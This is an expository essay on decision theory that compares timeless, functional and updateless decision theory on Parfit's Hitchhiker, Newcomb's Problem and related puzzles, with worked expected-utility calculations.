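Here *A* is a possible output, *O* is a possible outcome, and the arrow with a box means "would lead to". The agent sets the output to *A*, cuts it off from whatever would normally determine it, and recomputes everything that depends on it. The agent does this for each possible output and returns the one with the highest expected utility.

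Timeless decision theory must cut the output of an agent's computation off from its origins to avoid a contradiction. Suppose that act 7 is worth 7 and act 6 is worth 6. An agent who has already valued act 7 considers act 6 and reasons, "I always choose the best act, so if I chose act 6, it would have to be worth at least 7." The inference is valid given that premise, but it contradicts the fact that act 6 is worth 6. After this cut, the agent no longer draws conclusions about why it would have chosen act 6, so the contradiction does not arise.

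Drescher replied that TDT could also start from a physical act, as other decision theories do. One would then ask what would be true "if-timelessly" the hitchhiker paid. The answer covers everything that depends on the computation the hitchhiker carries out, including its effects wherever else it runs. Drescher thought this was the same theory in different words, and that this wording made it easier to compare with other theories.

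In Newcomb's Problem, Output has arrows to the act and to the prediction, and the prediction determines whether the closed box contains $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares set the predictor's accuracy at 99 per cent. If the agent sets Output to "one box", the closed box is full with probability 0.99. If she sets it to "two boxes", the closed box is full with probability 0.01, and she collects the other $1,000 in either case:

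$$\text{One box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{Two boxes: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

A causal agent sets the act instead, so the probability that the box is full is the same whether it takes one box or two. Whatever that probability is, taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

In his 2009 article, Yudkowsky used the argument about the calculators to respond to the criticism that he had assumed the conclusion he wanted by letting the prediction change whenever the decision does. If the agent has inspected her own mind and the predictor's, does not yet know what she will choose, and still expects the prediction to match her choice, her graph needs a common node for the unknown answer.

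That is a good argument for including the node, but a weaker one for doing surgery there. Yudkowsky (2010) notes that one can use a timeless diagram without accepting timeless decision theory. A causal theorist could draw the whole diagram, use Output to forecast what she will find in the box, and still do surgery on Act rather than Output when she chooses.

Yudkowsky tries to close this gap with the example of Bob, a causal decision theorist. Bob watches a thousand games, and whenever he sees a player take only the closed box, he correctly expects it to contain a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he evaluates his options as though his choice were no longer linked to the box's contents. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. Bob can answer that he has not changed his mind about how the game works, because if he expects to take both boxes, he will bet that the closed one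 is empty. He uses the surgery separately, to work out what his act would cause.

A timeless agent also cuts an arrow. She imagines the same mind in the same state giving a different output, which is as impossible as what Bob imagines. Yudkowsky concedes this but argues that Bob can tell his scenario is impossible, because in it one computation gives different answers in two places. The timeless agent imagines the same answer everywhere, and she doesn't know which answers are impossible until she has decided. This is an advantage, but nobody has a general account of what would follow if a computation gave a different answer from the one it gives.

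Yudkowsky also argues that timeless predictions, unlike causal ones, hold up when tested. If a timeless agent takes both boxes once out of curiosity, she finds one empty, as she had calculated. A causal agent who has not yet decided, and who has seen that box filled in 63 games out of 100, may give it a 63 per cent chance of being full if he takes both. He might add a $100 side bet that pays five for one if the box is full, and he would lose it. But a similar test at the cash machine favours the causal theorist. If the hitchhiker refuses to pay out of curiosity, he keeps his $1,000 and stays in town. He would have to start the test in the desert to see the result that a timeless agent associates with refusing.

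### What the hitchhiker does with his arrival

In Newcomb's Problem, the agent chooses before she has seen anything that depends on her output. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the agent already knows he has reached town when he decides whether to pay, and in the timeless diagram his arrival depends on the output he is about to choose.

In Yudkowsky's 2009 article, an agent who already knows a fact that depends on his output recomputes what that fact would have been had the output been different. Yudkowsky calls the driver Omega, a stock name for a very reliable predictor. He writes that the agent in town will reason that if he had decided not to pay, "then Omega would have left me in the desert". Refusing therefore has a lower expected utility than paying, even after the rescue. The agent needs no bond to reach this conclusion, and he reaches it even if the driver made her prediction without his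 knowledge.

The instruction to recompute the arrival leaves more than one way to do the sum. To see how much depends on it, take first a hitchhiker who ignores the instruction and keeps his arrival fixed. He sets Output to "refuse" and then conditions on being in town. The driver takes only people she expects to pay, so he has to suppose that she misread him. That was unlikely beforehand, but given his arrival and his refusal it is certain:

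$$\text{Refuse, arrival fixed: } 0 \qquad\qquad \text{Pay, arrival fixed: } -1{,}000$$

He refuses, as the causal theorist does. Moving the surgery from Act to Output is enough to change the choice in Newcomb's Problem, but not at the cash machine.

Suppose instead that he forgets he has arrived. He sets Output, gives the prediction the probability it had before he saw anything, and calculates the expected value of each choice. This is the same calculation as for the two policies in the desert. He pays, because paying has an expected value of −$10,990 and refusing has one of −$990,000.

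He could also recompute his arrival but keep what it has taught him about the driver. Pearl has a standard procedure for asking how an observed case would otherwise have gone. The reasoner uses the observations to update beliefs about the background facts (abduction), sets the variable by hand (action), and recomputes everything downstream with the updated background facts in place (prediction). Neither Yudkowsky's 2009 article nor his 2010 paper gives figures for the hitchhiker on this procedure, so the calculation below is new, but it uses the same payoffs and accuracy.

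The background fact here is whether the driver reads this hitchhiker correctly. Assume that she does with probability 0.99, and otherwise mistakes a payer for a non-payer or the reverse. Let *q* be the probability he assigned to his output being "pay" before taking his arrival into account.

**Abduction.** He is in town, so either he is a payer and she read him correctly, or he is a refuser and she misread him. The probability that she read him correctly is now

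$$r = \frac{0.99\,q}{0.99\,q + 0.01\,(1-q)}$$

**Action.** He sets Output to "pay" or to "refuse" and leaves *r* unchanged.

**Prediction.** If he would pay, he reaches town only if she reads him correctly. If he would refuse, he reaches town only if she misreads him. So

$$\text{Pay: } -1{,}000\,r - 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-r)$$

$$\text{Refuse: } -1{,}000{,}000\,r$$

Paying is better when *r* is greater than 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.5003. Putting this back into the formula for *r* gives

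$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{1}{99}\times\frac{1{,}000}{999}$$

which means that *q* must be more than about 1.001 per cent.

| Earlier probability of paying (*q*) | Probability that she read him correctly (*r*) | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.02% | −$909,926 | −$90,164 |
| 1% | 50% | −$500,500 | −$500,000 |
| 50% | 99% | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| 99% | 99.99% | −$1,102 | −$999,898 |

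At 50 per cent, he learns nothing about the driver's accuracy from his arrival, so the result is the same as if he had forgotten that he arrived. In the top row, a hitchhiker who is almost sure that he would refuse concludes from his arrival that the driver probably misread him. He then imagines being a payer but assumes that she would still have misread him, taken him for a refuser and left him to die. So he refuses, as he had expected to. A hitchhiker who expects to pay finds that paying is better by nearly a million dollars.

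Both expectations confirm themselves, so the procedure is a poor guide to what he should do. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise evidential decision theory for a similar problem. An evidential agent who is certain that she will take one act cannot evaluate the other, so with suitable starting beliefs she will do almost anything. A hitchhiker who follows Pearl's steps can evaluate both acts unless he is certain from the start, but the verdict still depends on his forecast of his own choice.

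The threshold of 1 per cent also depends on whether the driver's two kinds of mistake are correlated. An accuracy of 99 per cent fixes how often she misreads payers and how often she misreads refusers, but not whether someone she would misread if he were a payer is also someone she would misread if he were a refuser. If the two mistakes are independent, his chance of a ride is 0.99 + 0.01*r* when he sets Output to "pay" and 1 − 0.99*r* when he sets it to "refuse", where *r* is still the probability, after his arrival, that he is a payer. Paying is better once *r* exceeds about 1.1 per cent, which happens when *q* exceeds about 0.011 per cent, or 1 in 9,000.

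Yudkowsky's 2009 article clearly rules out holding the hitchhiker's arrival fixed. It does not settle whether he also gives up what his arrival taught him about the driver, and the phrase "rest of universe" in the formula may or may not include that knowledge. A hitchhiker who expects to keep his word pays either way.

### Forgetting and cutting

In *Operationalizing FDT*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, Vivek Hebbar separates two choices in defining the surgery: what the agent sets, and whether he is instructed to forget what he has observed downstream of it. In the usual surgery, the agent sets a physical act. Everything downstream of the act is still in the future, so he cannot have observed any of it, and the instruction to forget makes no difference. The instruction matters when he sets the output of a computation, because he may already have observed something downstream of that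 output, as the hitchhiker has.

The other choice is whether to cut the arrows that lead into the output. Without the cut, supposing that the output is "pay" also changes the agent's beliefs about whatever might have produced that output, as any ordinary piece of evidence would. Hebbar sets out the four combinations in a table. Applied to the hitchhiker at the cash machine, they give these results:

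| | Keep what he knows about downstream nodes | Forget what he knows about downstream nodes |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut the arrows into the output** | Refuses | Pays |
| **Leave the arrows into the output** | Refuses (this is evidential decision theory) | Pays |

Only forgetting affects what the hitchhiker does. Cutting the incoming arrows matters in another of Hebbar's cases, logical XOR blackmail. Early in life, someone finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does not affect whether she dies. If she forgets what is downstream but leaves the incoming arrows in place, she burns the money, because burning it still means that she will live. If she also cuts the arrows, she keeps the $10.

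Hebbar doubts that anyone could ever be in this position, and he is unsure which combination is better. He is drawn to leaving the arrows in place because that seems more likely to make an agent cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does. But his best guess at a full definition includes both the cut and the forgetting.

Hebbar argues for forgetting by starting from the verdict that the hitchhiker should pay. For him to pay without having committed himself beforehand, the surgery has to erase his knowledge that he is in town. Hebbar accepts that a reader may reject the whole analysis and hold that the hitchhiker should pay only if he made some commitment. The table therefore shows what paying requires, and a theorist who thinks the hitchhiker should keep his money will choose from the left-hand column.

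Pearl's three steps do not fit any of the four cells. A hitchhiker who follows them forgets that he arrived but remembers what his arrival implied about the driver. Hebbar's definition requires him to forget more than his arrival, but he must still remember how arrivals depend on outputs, or he could not recompute anything. For ordinary events, he can go back to the probabilities he had beforehand. Hebbar leaves open how an agent should do this for a logical fact and how to work out the graph.

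### An input that selects the node

Functional decision theory (FDT) reaches the same result without a separate instruction to forget. Yudkowsky and Soares write its rule as

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

The letters mean the same as in the rule for causal decision theory, except that *G* now also contains the outputs of computations. The underlines mark the name of a variable in the agent's model. The agent can have a variable called "what FDT returns when I find myself in town" without knowing its value, just as the woman with the calculators had a variable for 678 × 987.

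The causal rule conditions on the observation *x*, whereas here *x* appears only in the name of the variable. The model contains one output node for each possible input, and the agent sets the node for the input he receives. The hitchhiker in town therefore sets the node for "town". Because he does not condition on being in town, the probability of a ride is still 0.99 if that node is "pay" and 0.01 if it is "refuse". He gets the same figures as in the desert, so he pays.

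An agent who never conditions on what he sees can still respond to information. Suppose he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, and a forecast that is always right will tell him whether it will rain. Getting wet would cost him $10 and carrying an umbrella costs $1. When he hears that it will rain, he sets the node for the input "rain", which controls what he does only on days when rain is forecast. Setting it to "take the umbrella" saves him $9 on those days and changes nothing on the others, so he gains $2.70 on average. An agent who had updated on the forecast would put the gain at $9, but he would also take the umbrella.

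The two methods give different results in the desert because the node for "town" affects the driver's prediction as well as controlling the hitchhiker's act in town. Her prediction in turn affects the probability that the hitchhiker ever receives the input "town".

An agent who follows the FDT equation conditions on no observation, whereas the agent in Yudkowsky's 2009 description of TDT keeps most of what he knows and recomputes only what depends on the output. The two methods give the same result for the hitchhiker, provided that he completely forgets his arrival, but they can differ when the observation does not depend on the output, as with the coin toss in counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they would prefer the agent to choose among whole policies, although this makes no difference to any case in their paper.

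Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, without giving a reason, that an agent who follows FDT is certain that she does, and stays certain whatever she supposes. On this assumption, when the hitchhiker imagines refusing, he imagines that FDT recommends refusal, and the driver's prediction changes because she foresees what FDT would recommend. If he instead imagined departing from the theory on a whim that nobody could have foreseen, he would have no reason to imagine a different prediction, and refusing would again look $1,000 better. Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer, since their agent weighs possible results of her decision procedure, and a whim would not be one of them. But this answer depends on a view of what choosing is, which a causal theorist need not share.

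### The version with two transparent boxes

In Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's Problem, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in box A behind on seeing that both boxes are full. Suppose the agent sees two full boxes. The contents of box B depend on the prediction, which depends on what the agent does on seeing both boxes full, so this observation is downstream of the agent's output. In the hitchhiker's diagram, his view of the town is likewise downstream of his output.

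The payoffs match as well. Suppose that an agent who finds box B empty takes both boxes, since she has no reason to leave the $1,000:

| Parfit's Hitchhiker | Value | Transparent boxes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the ride and pays | −$1,000 | Sees box B full and takes only B | $1,000,000 |
| Gets the ride and refuses | $0 | Sees box B full and takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Sees box B empty and takes both | $1,000 |

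Each value on the right is $1,001,000 more than the one beside it. Adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which choice is better, and the accuracy is 99 per cent in both cases, so any theory that compares expected utilities on the same graph has to treat the two cases alike.

Yudkowsky and Soares do the calculation for an agent called Fiona, who follows FDT. They allow for some doubt about what she would do if box B were empty. Let *e* be the probability that she would then take both boxes. She sees that box B is full, so she sets the node for the input "full":

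$$\text{Take one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000\,e = 990{,}000 + 10\,e$$

$$\text{Take both: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000\,e = 10{,}010 + 990\,e$$

With *e* equal to 1, these come to $990,010 and $11,000. The difference is $979,010, which is also the difference between paying and refusing in the desert. Fiona takes one box, although she can see the $1,000 in the other and knows that nothing will now remove the million.

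The paper's formula for this case mistakenly lists the full box as something Fiona conditions on, but the calculation leaves it out. If she did condition on seeing a full box after setting the node, she would get $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one, so she would take both.

Schwarz rejects this verdict along with the theory's advice not to pay the blackmailer. He thinks the victim should pay because the blackmail is already under way. The same reasoning applies here, since the box is full and Fiona no longer has to worry about an empty one. Fiona agrees that the box is full and that, given what she sees, taking both would leave her with more money. She still takes one because the equation compares the two outputs using only the probabilities that held before she looked.

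## How updateless decision theory chooses a response to each input

Fiona chose her response to the input "full" using the probabilities she held before she looked. Dai had already built a theory on that idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009). In his updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent supposes that its own program returns a certain output, then works out what would happen in the rest of the world. UDT does this without a causal graph or surgery.

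### The parts of the algorithm

Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which contains all its memories and sense data. It has to return another string, Y, which is its decision. It can't find the right Y by running S, because the aim is to work out what S should be.

A program "calls" S when it gives S an input and uses the output. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S on X receives Y, and Dai refers to the results as the computational consequences of Y. A choice can also affect programs that never call S. Suppose another program, S′, has different code but always gives the same output as S. The behavior of any program that calls S′ then depends on what S returns. Dai refers to these effects as logical consequences. They can be partial, as with a program that always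 returns just the first bit of S's output.

Dai treats the physical universe as another program, with S running inside it. The agent may not know which program the universe is, so S contains a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, called world programs. For a general theory, Dai suggests a list that covers every mathematical structure, but a short list is enough for most puzzles. Each world program has an execution history, a record of everything that happens when it runs. The agent's utility function, U, takes one history for each program on the list and assigns a single number to the whole set.

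If the agent's preferences about one world program do not depend on what happens in the others, U computes a weighted average by multiplying each program's probability by the utility of its history and adding up the results. So in Dai's algorithm, U includes the agent's ordinary uncertainty about which world he lives in. Those probabilities are set when S is written, and later input does not change them.

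The agent may also be unsure about mathematics. Once he supposes that S returns Y, each world program can run in only one way, but he may not be able to work out which. Dai gives this job to a subroutine that he calls the mathematical intuition. For each possible Y, it supplies a probability distribution over sets of histories, written P with a subscript Y. The algorithm then returns the output with the highest expected utility:

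$$Y^* = \underset{Y}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{\langle E_1, E_2, \ldots\rangle} P_Y(\langle E_1, E_2, \ldots\rangle)\; U(\langle E_1, E_2, \ldots\rangle)$$

Here E1 is a possible history of P1, E2 is a possible history of P2, and so on.

Dai does not specify how the mathematical intuition produces its probabilities, and he calls uncertainty about mathematics an open problem. Another open problem is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He uses expected utility as a placeholder, since he isn't sure that it is the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. UDT in this form therefore lacks its hardest component, the mathematical intuition, but it still gives definite answers in cases simple enough for a person to work out the probabilities by hand.

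### The hitchhiker as a program

Dai's post has no program for Parfit's Hitchhiker, but it has one for counterfactual mugging, a problem about a predictor and a coin toss. The same approach works for the driver:

```python
def P(misread):
    prediction = S("in town")            # the driver reads his face
    if misread:
        prediction = opposite(prediction)
    if prediction == "refuse":
        return -1000000                  # she leaves him in the desert
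    if S("in town") == "pay":            # he reaches the cash machine
        return -1000
    return 0
```

The function "opposite" turns "pay" into "refuse" and "refuse" into "pay". The program returns only the hitchhiker's utility because the calculation doesn't need a full history. The label "in town" stands for the string of all the memories and sense data he would have at the cash machine. A real driver could not know that string exactly, so her call to S is a simplified model of how she predicts his choice from his face.

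There are two world programs. In P1, the driver reads him correctly, and in P2 she misreads him. They have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The hitchhiker supposes that S returns "pay" on the input "in town" and traces both programs, then does the same for "refuse":

| Output of S on "in town" | P1: she reads him correctly (0.99) | P2: she misreads him (0.01) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
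| Pay | She expects payment and gives the ride, and he pays: −$1,000 | She expects refusal and leaves him: −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | She expects refusal and leaves him: −$1,000,000 | She expects payment and gives the ride, and he refuses: $0 | −$990,000 |

The hitchhiker gets these same figures for the two policies whether he calculates them in the desert or at the cash machine. He pays because S has only one output for the input "in town", and that output determines both what the driver predicts and what the hitchhiker does at the cash machine.

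The result depends on how the programmer writes the driver. Suppose she has the driver call "Copy", a duplicate of the hitchhiker's code, instead of S itself, and Copy returns "pay". If the hitchhiker supposes a different output for S but leaves Copy alone, the driver makes the same prediction either way. Paying then has an expected utility of −$10,990, and refusing −$10,000. Refusing is better by $990, the same figure the causal theorist gets for a hitchhiker in the desert who thinks a ride 99 per cent likely.

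Both versions of the program run identically on the output S actually gives. They differ only in what would happen if S gave a different output, which is what causal and updateless theorists disagree about. The version with Copy gives the updateless answer only if the mathematical intuition identifies Copy and S as computing the same thing, so that changing one changes both. Dai's logical consequences are meant to cover this. But a causal theorist can fairly object that the program with two calls to S assumes the dependence he denies, so tracing it will not persuade him.

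### What the input does

The updateless hitchhiker uses the input "in town" to find the places where the world programs depend on what S returns for that input. An agent who updates would treat the input as evidence about the world, but the updateless hitchhiker leaves the probabilities of P1 and P2 at 0.99 and 0.01, as they were before he arrived.

His choice depends on keeping both. If he discarded every history in which he fails to reach town, "pay" would leave him with the history from P1, worth −$1,000, and "refuse" would leave him with the one from P2, worth $0. He would then refuse, as the timeless agent does when he holds his arrival fixed.

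There are programs he can safely leave out of the sum. Suppose that he had originally given a probability of 0.9 to a third program, P3, in which he stays at home that day and his utility is zero. The other two then have probabilities of 0.099 and 0.001:

$$\text{Pay: } 0.9 \times 0 + 0.099 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.001 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -1{,}099$$

$$\text{Refuse: } 0.9 \times 0 + 0.099 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) + 0.001 \times 0 = -99{,}000$$

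Both figures are a tenth of what they were, and paying is still far better. P3 adds the same amount whether the hitchhiker pays or not, so he can ignore it. Dai points out that an agent who does this doesn't need to set the program's probability to zero and scale up the other probabilities, as an agent who updated would.

Under Dai's test, a program can be ignored only if it never calls S on the input received and is logically independent of the output. P3 meets both conditions. A program in which the driver consults Copy, expects a refusal and leaves him in the desert meets the first condition, because it never calls S on "in town". It fails the second, because Copy always gives the same output as S. P1 fails the test under either output, even though "refuse" gives it a history in which he dies in the desert.

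### How an agent who never updates can still learn

An agent who never updates can still learn from observations, much as he can respond to a rain forecast. Dai's example is an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them all, one at a time, without putting any back. Before each draw, S receives the list of colours drawn so far and returns a probability that the next ball will be red. If the ball is red, the base-2 logarithm of that probability is added to the score. If it is white, the logarithm of one minus the probability is added instead. Logarithms of numbers below one are negative, so the best possible score is zero, and a confident mistake lowers the score sharply.

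There are 10!, or 3,628,800, orders in which the ten balls can come out, and S cares about its average score over all of them. Suppose that it receives the input "red", meaning that one ball has come out and it was red. Half the orders begin with a red ball. The other half never call S on this input, and nothing in them depends on what it would return, so they add the same amount to the average whatever it says. In the half that matter, four of the nine remaining balls are red. If S returns the probability *p*, the part of its average score that depends on *p* is

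$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{4}{9}\log_2 p + \frac{5}{9}\log_2 (1-p)\right]$$

This is highest when *p* is 4/9, which is also the answer an agent would give after updating on the red ball. The factor of one half appears because S still counts the orders that begin with white, but it doesn't change which *p* is best.

Dai's post includes a sample run in which the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then three whites. S's predicted probability of red starts at 0.5, falls to 0.444 after the first red ball and 0.375 after the second, and reaches zero once all the red balls are gone. S's total score is about −7.98, and it would be the same for any order of draws, because the 252 possible colour sequences are equally likely and S's predictions multiply out to 1/252 for each. An agent who ignored the draws and always said 0.5 would score −10.

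Here, updating and UDT recommend the same predictions because nothing in the excluded half depends on the output. They would differ if, whenever the first ball was white, someone worked out what S would have said after a red one and added a bonus for a high number. UDT would then return something above 4/9 on the input "red", while an agent who had updated on seeing the red ball would consider the bonus irrelevant and stay at 4/9. Parfit's Hitchhiker has the same kind of dependence, since what the driver does in the desert depends on what S would return in town.

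### Two copies that must choose differently

Under the 2009 version of the theory, now called UDT1, an agent chooses the best output for each input only when it receives that input. Dai had assumed these separate choices would form the best overall policy, but in February 2010 he described a case where they do not.

A predictor copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise. Both copies run the same program, S, with their number as input.

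The copy with number 1 considers what its choice implies about the other's. Suppose that S returning A on 1 implies that S returns A on 2. By symmetry, B on 1 implies B on 2. The copies then always match and get nothing, which can't be the best they can do. Suppose instead that A on 1 implies B on 2, and that B on 1 implies A on 2. Both letters now seem to earn $10, so the copy is indifferent and may as well choose A. But the copy with number 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

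Dai's revised theory, UDT1.1, has the agent put the input aside and compare whole policies. With two inputs and two outputs there are four:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way, for example by choosing the policy that gives A on 1 and B on 2. Each copy looks at its number only after making this choice, and then returns the matching letter.

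A designer could also make UDT1 succeed by giving it a mathematical intuition that is certain the copy with number 1 will choose A and the copy with number 2 will choose B. Each copy would then find that the letter predicted for it was the better choice, and both predictions would come true. But an intuition with the letters swapped would work equally well. The designer needs a general reason to build in one or the other, and that reason can't simply be that the designer already knows which answers win.

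UDT1 can also lead to a poor outcome through self-confirming expectations. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent how it landed and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent who follows UDT1 and expects his simulated counterpart to take $10 will take $10 himself. If the counterpart expects the same of him, neither has any reason to change. Under UDT1.1, the agent compares "take $20 either way" with "take $10 either way" and chooses the $20.

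Comparing policies can take a lot of computation, since twenty possible inputs with two outputs each give more than a million policies. UDT1.1 also relies on the copies having the same code and the same preferences. Dai doubted that reasoning about logical connections alone could produce a fair outcome among agents who differ in either.

A policy is in effect a lookup table. In the 2009 discussion beneath his original post, Dai imagined an algorithm that returns whatever its creator would have written in a giant table of responses, given unlimited time and computing power. The algorithm's behaviour depends on the creator's own decision theory. A causal theorist who builds a machine to travel in the desert will enter "pay" for the input "in town" if the driver has not yet examined the machine, because the entry will affect what she finds. If she has already predicted the machine's behaviour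 from what she knows of its builder, he will enter "refuse". An agent who follows UDT1.1 pays in both cases, as long as the driver's prediction depends on his policy, because he counts every consequence of the policy and not just the effects of writing it down.

### McAllister's statement of the two versions

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states both versions formally. He writes *E* for a sequence of execution histories, one for each world program, and *M* for the mathematical intuition. In UDT1, *M* takes an input, an output and a sequence of histories, and gives the probability that those histories would occur if the algorithm returned that output on that input. The expected utility of output *Y* on input *X* is

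$$\mathrm{EU}_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E)$$

In UDT1.1, a policy *f* replaces the input and the output:

$$\mathrm{EU}(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

The algorithm finds the policy *f*\* that maximizes this sum. When it receives an input *X*, it returns *f*\*(*X*). The input does not appear in the sum, so the agent can do the whole calculation before he has seen anything. If he remembers the result, he never has to calculate an expected utility again.

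For each policy, the probabilities *M* assigns must add up to one. McAllister notes that *M* does not need the full source code of the world programs, only enough information to assign probabilities to their histories.

This allows a different way of writing the hitchhiker's problem. Suppose that there is only one world program, and that its driver follows fixed rules far too complicated for the hitchhiker to trace. His uncertainty about whether she will read him correctly is then uncertainty about how a known program runs, so it belongs in *M* and not in the weights inside U:

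| History | U | *M* if the policy is to pay | *M* if the policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the ride and pays | −$1,000 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Gets the ride and refuses | $0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Dies in the desert | −$1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The sums are again −$10,990 and −$990,000. UDT1 gives the same figures because only one input matters here, so choosing an output for it is the same as choosing a policy.

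### Supposing an output and cutting a graph

Under both timeless decision theory (TDT) and UDT, the hitchhiker should consider what depends on the output of his computation. The theories differ on how he should suppose a different output and on what he should do with his observations. A more recent LessWrong post, *the entangled dimensions of decision theory*, treats these as separate but not fully independent axes for classifying decision theories.

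Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky summarised his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In that theory, the agent conditions on the initial state of its own decision computation before performing surgery on the output node. An agent that follows UDT1 has only the statement "S returns Y on X" and must use its mathematical intuition to infer the consequences.

TDT in effect splits the mathematical intuition's job into drawing the graph and recomputing it after the surgery. Pearl's rules cover the recomputing. Yudkowsky admits to gaps in how to draw the graph when one computation depends on another, or reasons about another without simulating it exactly, as the driver does when she reads the hitchhiker's face. So TDT has a more definite procedure than UDT once the graph exists, but how to draw the graph is still unsolved. Yudkowsky nonetheless considered this an improvement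 on causal decision theory, whose defenders, he thought, take their counterfactuals as given.

A comment under Yudkowsky's post calls his theory "causal" and the commenter's own "evidential". The commenter is almost certainly Dai, because the formulation he calls "mine" uses Dai's letter S for the agent's algorithm. Dai also seems to have thought of UDT as evidential at first, according to *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, another LessWrong post. To evaluate a strategy T, the commenter would take "S is logically equivalent to T" as a provisional axiom and recompute all his probabilities. T maps inputs to outputs, so he was already evaluating whole policies six months before UDT1.1.

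The difference between an axiom and surgery lies in what the agent may infer about things that do not depend on his output. Let *z* stand for the state of everything that is not downstream of the output, and *V* for his utility. If he treats the output as an axiom, he calculates

$$\sum_z P(z \mid S(X)=Y)\;\mathbb{E}(V \mid S(X)=Y,\, z)$$

If he performs surgery, he calculates

$$\sum_z P(z)\;\mathbb{E}(V \mid S(X)=Y,\, z)$$

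The sums are equal whenever the output provides no evidence about *z*. In the hitchhiker's case, *z* is whether the driver misreads him, which has probability 0.01 whether he would pay or refuse. Both methods therefore give −$10,990 for paying and −$990,000 for refusing.

Yudkowsky expected that conditioning on the computation's initial state would remove most of the difference. If an agent already knows exactly what beliefs and aims went into his decision, he should learn nothing more from the decision about the upbringing or genes that produced them. This works less well when the upstream fact is mathematical, as in Hebbar's logical XOR blackmail, where an agent who treats her output as evidence burns the $10.

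*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* defines a causal and an evidential version of UDT1.1 and calls the causal one standard. The two versions give different answers to Troll Bridge, a logical counterpart of the smoking lesion. The usual view is that the causal version gets it right, but the post's author finds the lesson of Troll Bridge unclear and thinks the evidential version does better on some other problems. Updatelessness therefore doesn't require a particular way of supposing that an algorithm gives a certain output.

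Taking the output as an axiom also permits the inference that surgery blocks, namely that if S returns act 6, then act 6 must be worth at least 7. A UDT agent avoids this inference if it substitutes "act 6" for the call to S and simply runs the world program, which then returns 6. But this is another requirement on the mathematical intuition, and Dai's formula does not guarantee that it will be met.

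TDT also resembles UDT1 more than UDT1.1 in what the agent chooses. A TDT agent chooses the output of one computation whose input is already filled in, so it can run into the same trouble as the numbered copies. Dai suspected this but said he did not understand TDT well enough to be sure.

Timeless and updateless decision theory give the hitchhiker the same counterfactuals if the timeless agent's graph contains the dependences that the updateless agent's mathematical intuition finds, and if the timeless agent forgets everything he learned by arriving. The timeless agent retains any observation that does not depend on his output. The updateless agent still counts the worlds that such an observation seems to rule out, and he will act to improve outcomes in those worlds if they depend on what he does. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that the updateless approach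 might have solved one of the problems that TDT had left open.

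## What a perfect driver predicts about someone who would never reach town

A driver who is right 99 times in 100 occasionally takes a refuser to town by mistake, so it makes sense to ask what a refuser would do at the cash machine. A perfect driver never makes this mistake, so a refuser can never be in town, yet she is supposed to leave him behind because of what he would do there. Leong (2018) points out in the LessWrong post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* that readers of the forum mostly agree that one should pay a perfect driver, although the case is surprisingly hard to define.

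### Three statements that cannot all be true

The difficulty comes from combining three statements:

1. The driver gives a ride only to people who will pay her in town.
2. This hitchhiker never pays.
3. The driver has brought this hitchhiker to town.

Three statements cannot all be true: the driver follows her rule, the man is in town, and he never pays. The first two imply that he will pay. Any two can be true together. If she follows her rule and he never pays, he is still in the desert. If she follows her rule and he is in town, he will pay. If he is in town and never pays, she made a mistake.

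In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, which is called the principle of explosion. Suppose the hitchhiker pays and does not pay. Since he pays, it is true that he pays or gives the driver his house. But he does not pay, so he must give her his house. The same steps would prove that he sings to her, or that he runs away. The driver needs one answer to "What would he do in town?", but every answer follows. All contradictory situations are also logically equivalent, so she could not tell one refuser from another by asking what each would do there.

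She might try to avoid this by checking whether the sentence "if he is in town, he pays" is true. On the simplest reading in logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. If her rule is to give a ride exactly when the sentence is true, she cannot follow it with someone who would refuse to pay. If she leaves him in the desert, he is not in town, so the sentence is true and she should have taken him. If she takes him, he refuses to pay, so the sentence is false and she should have left him.

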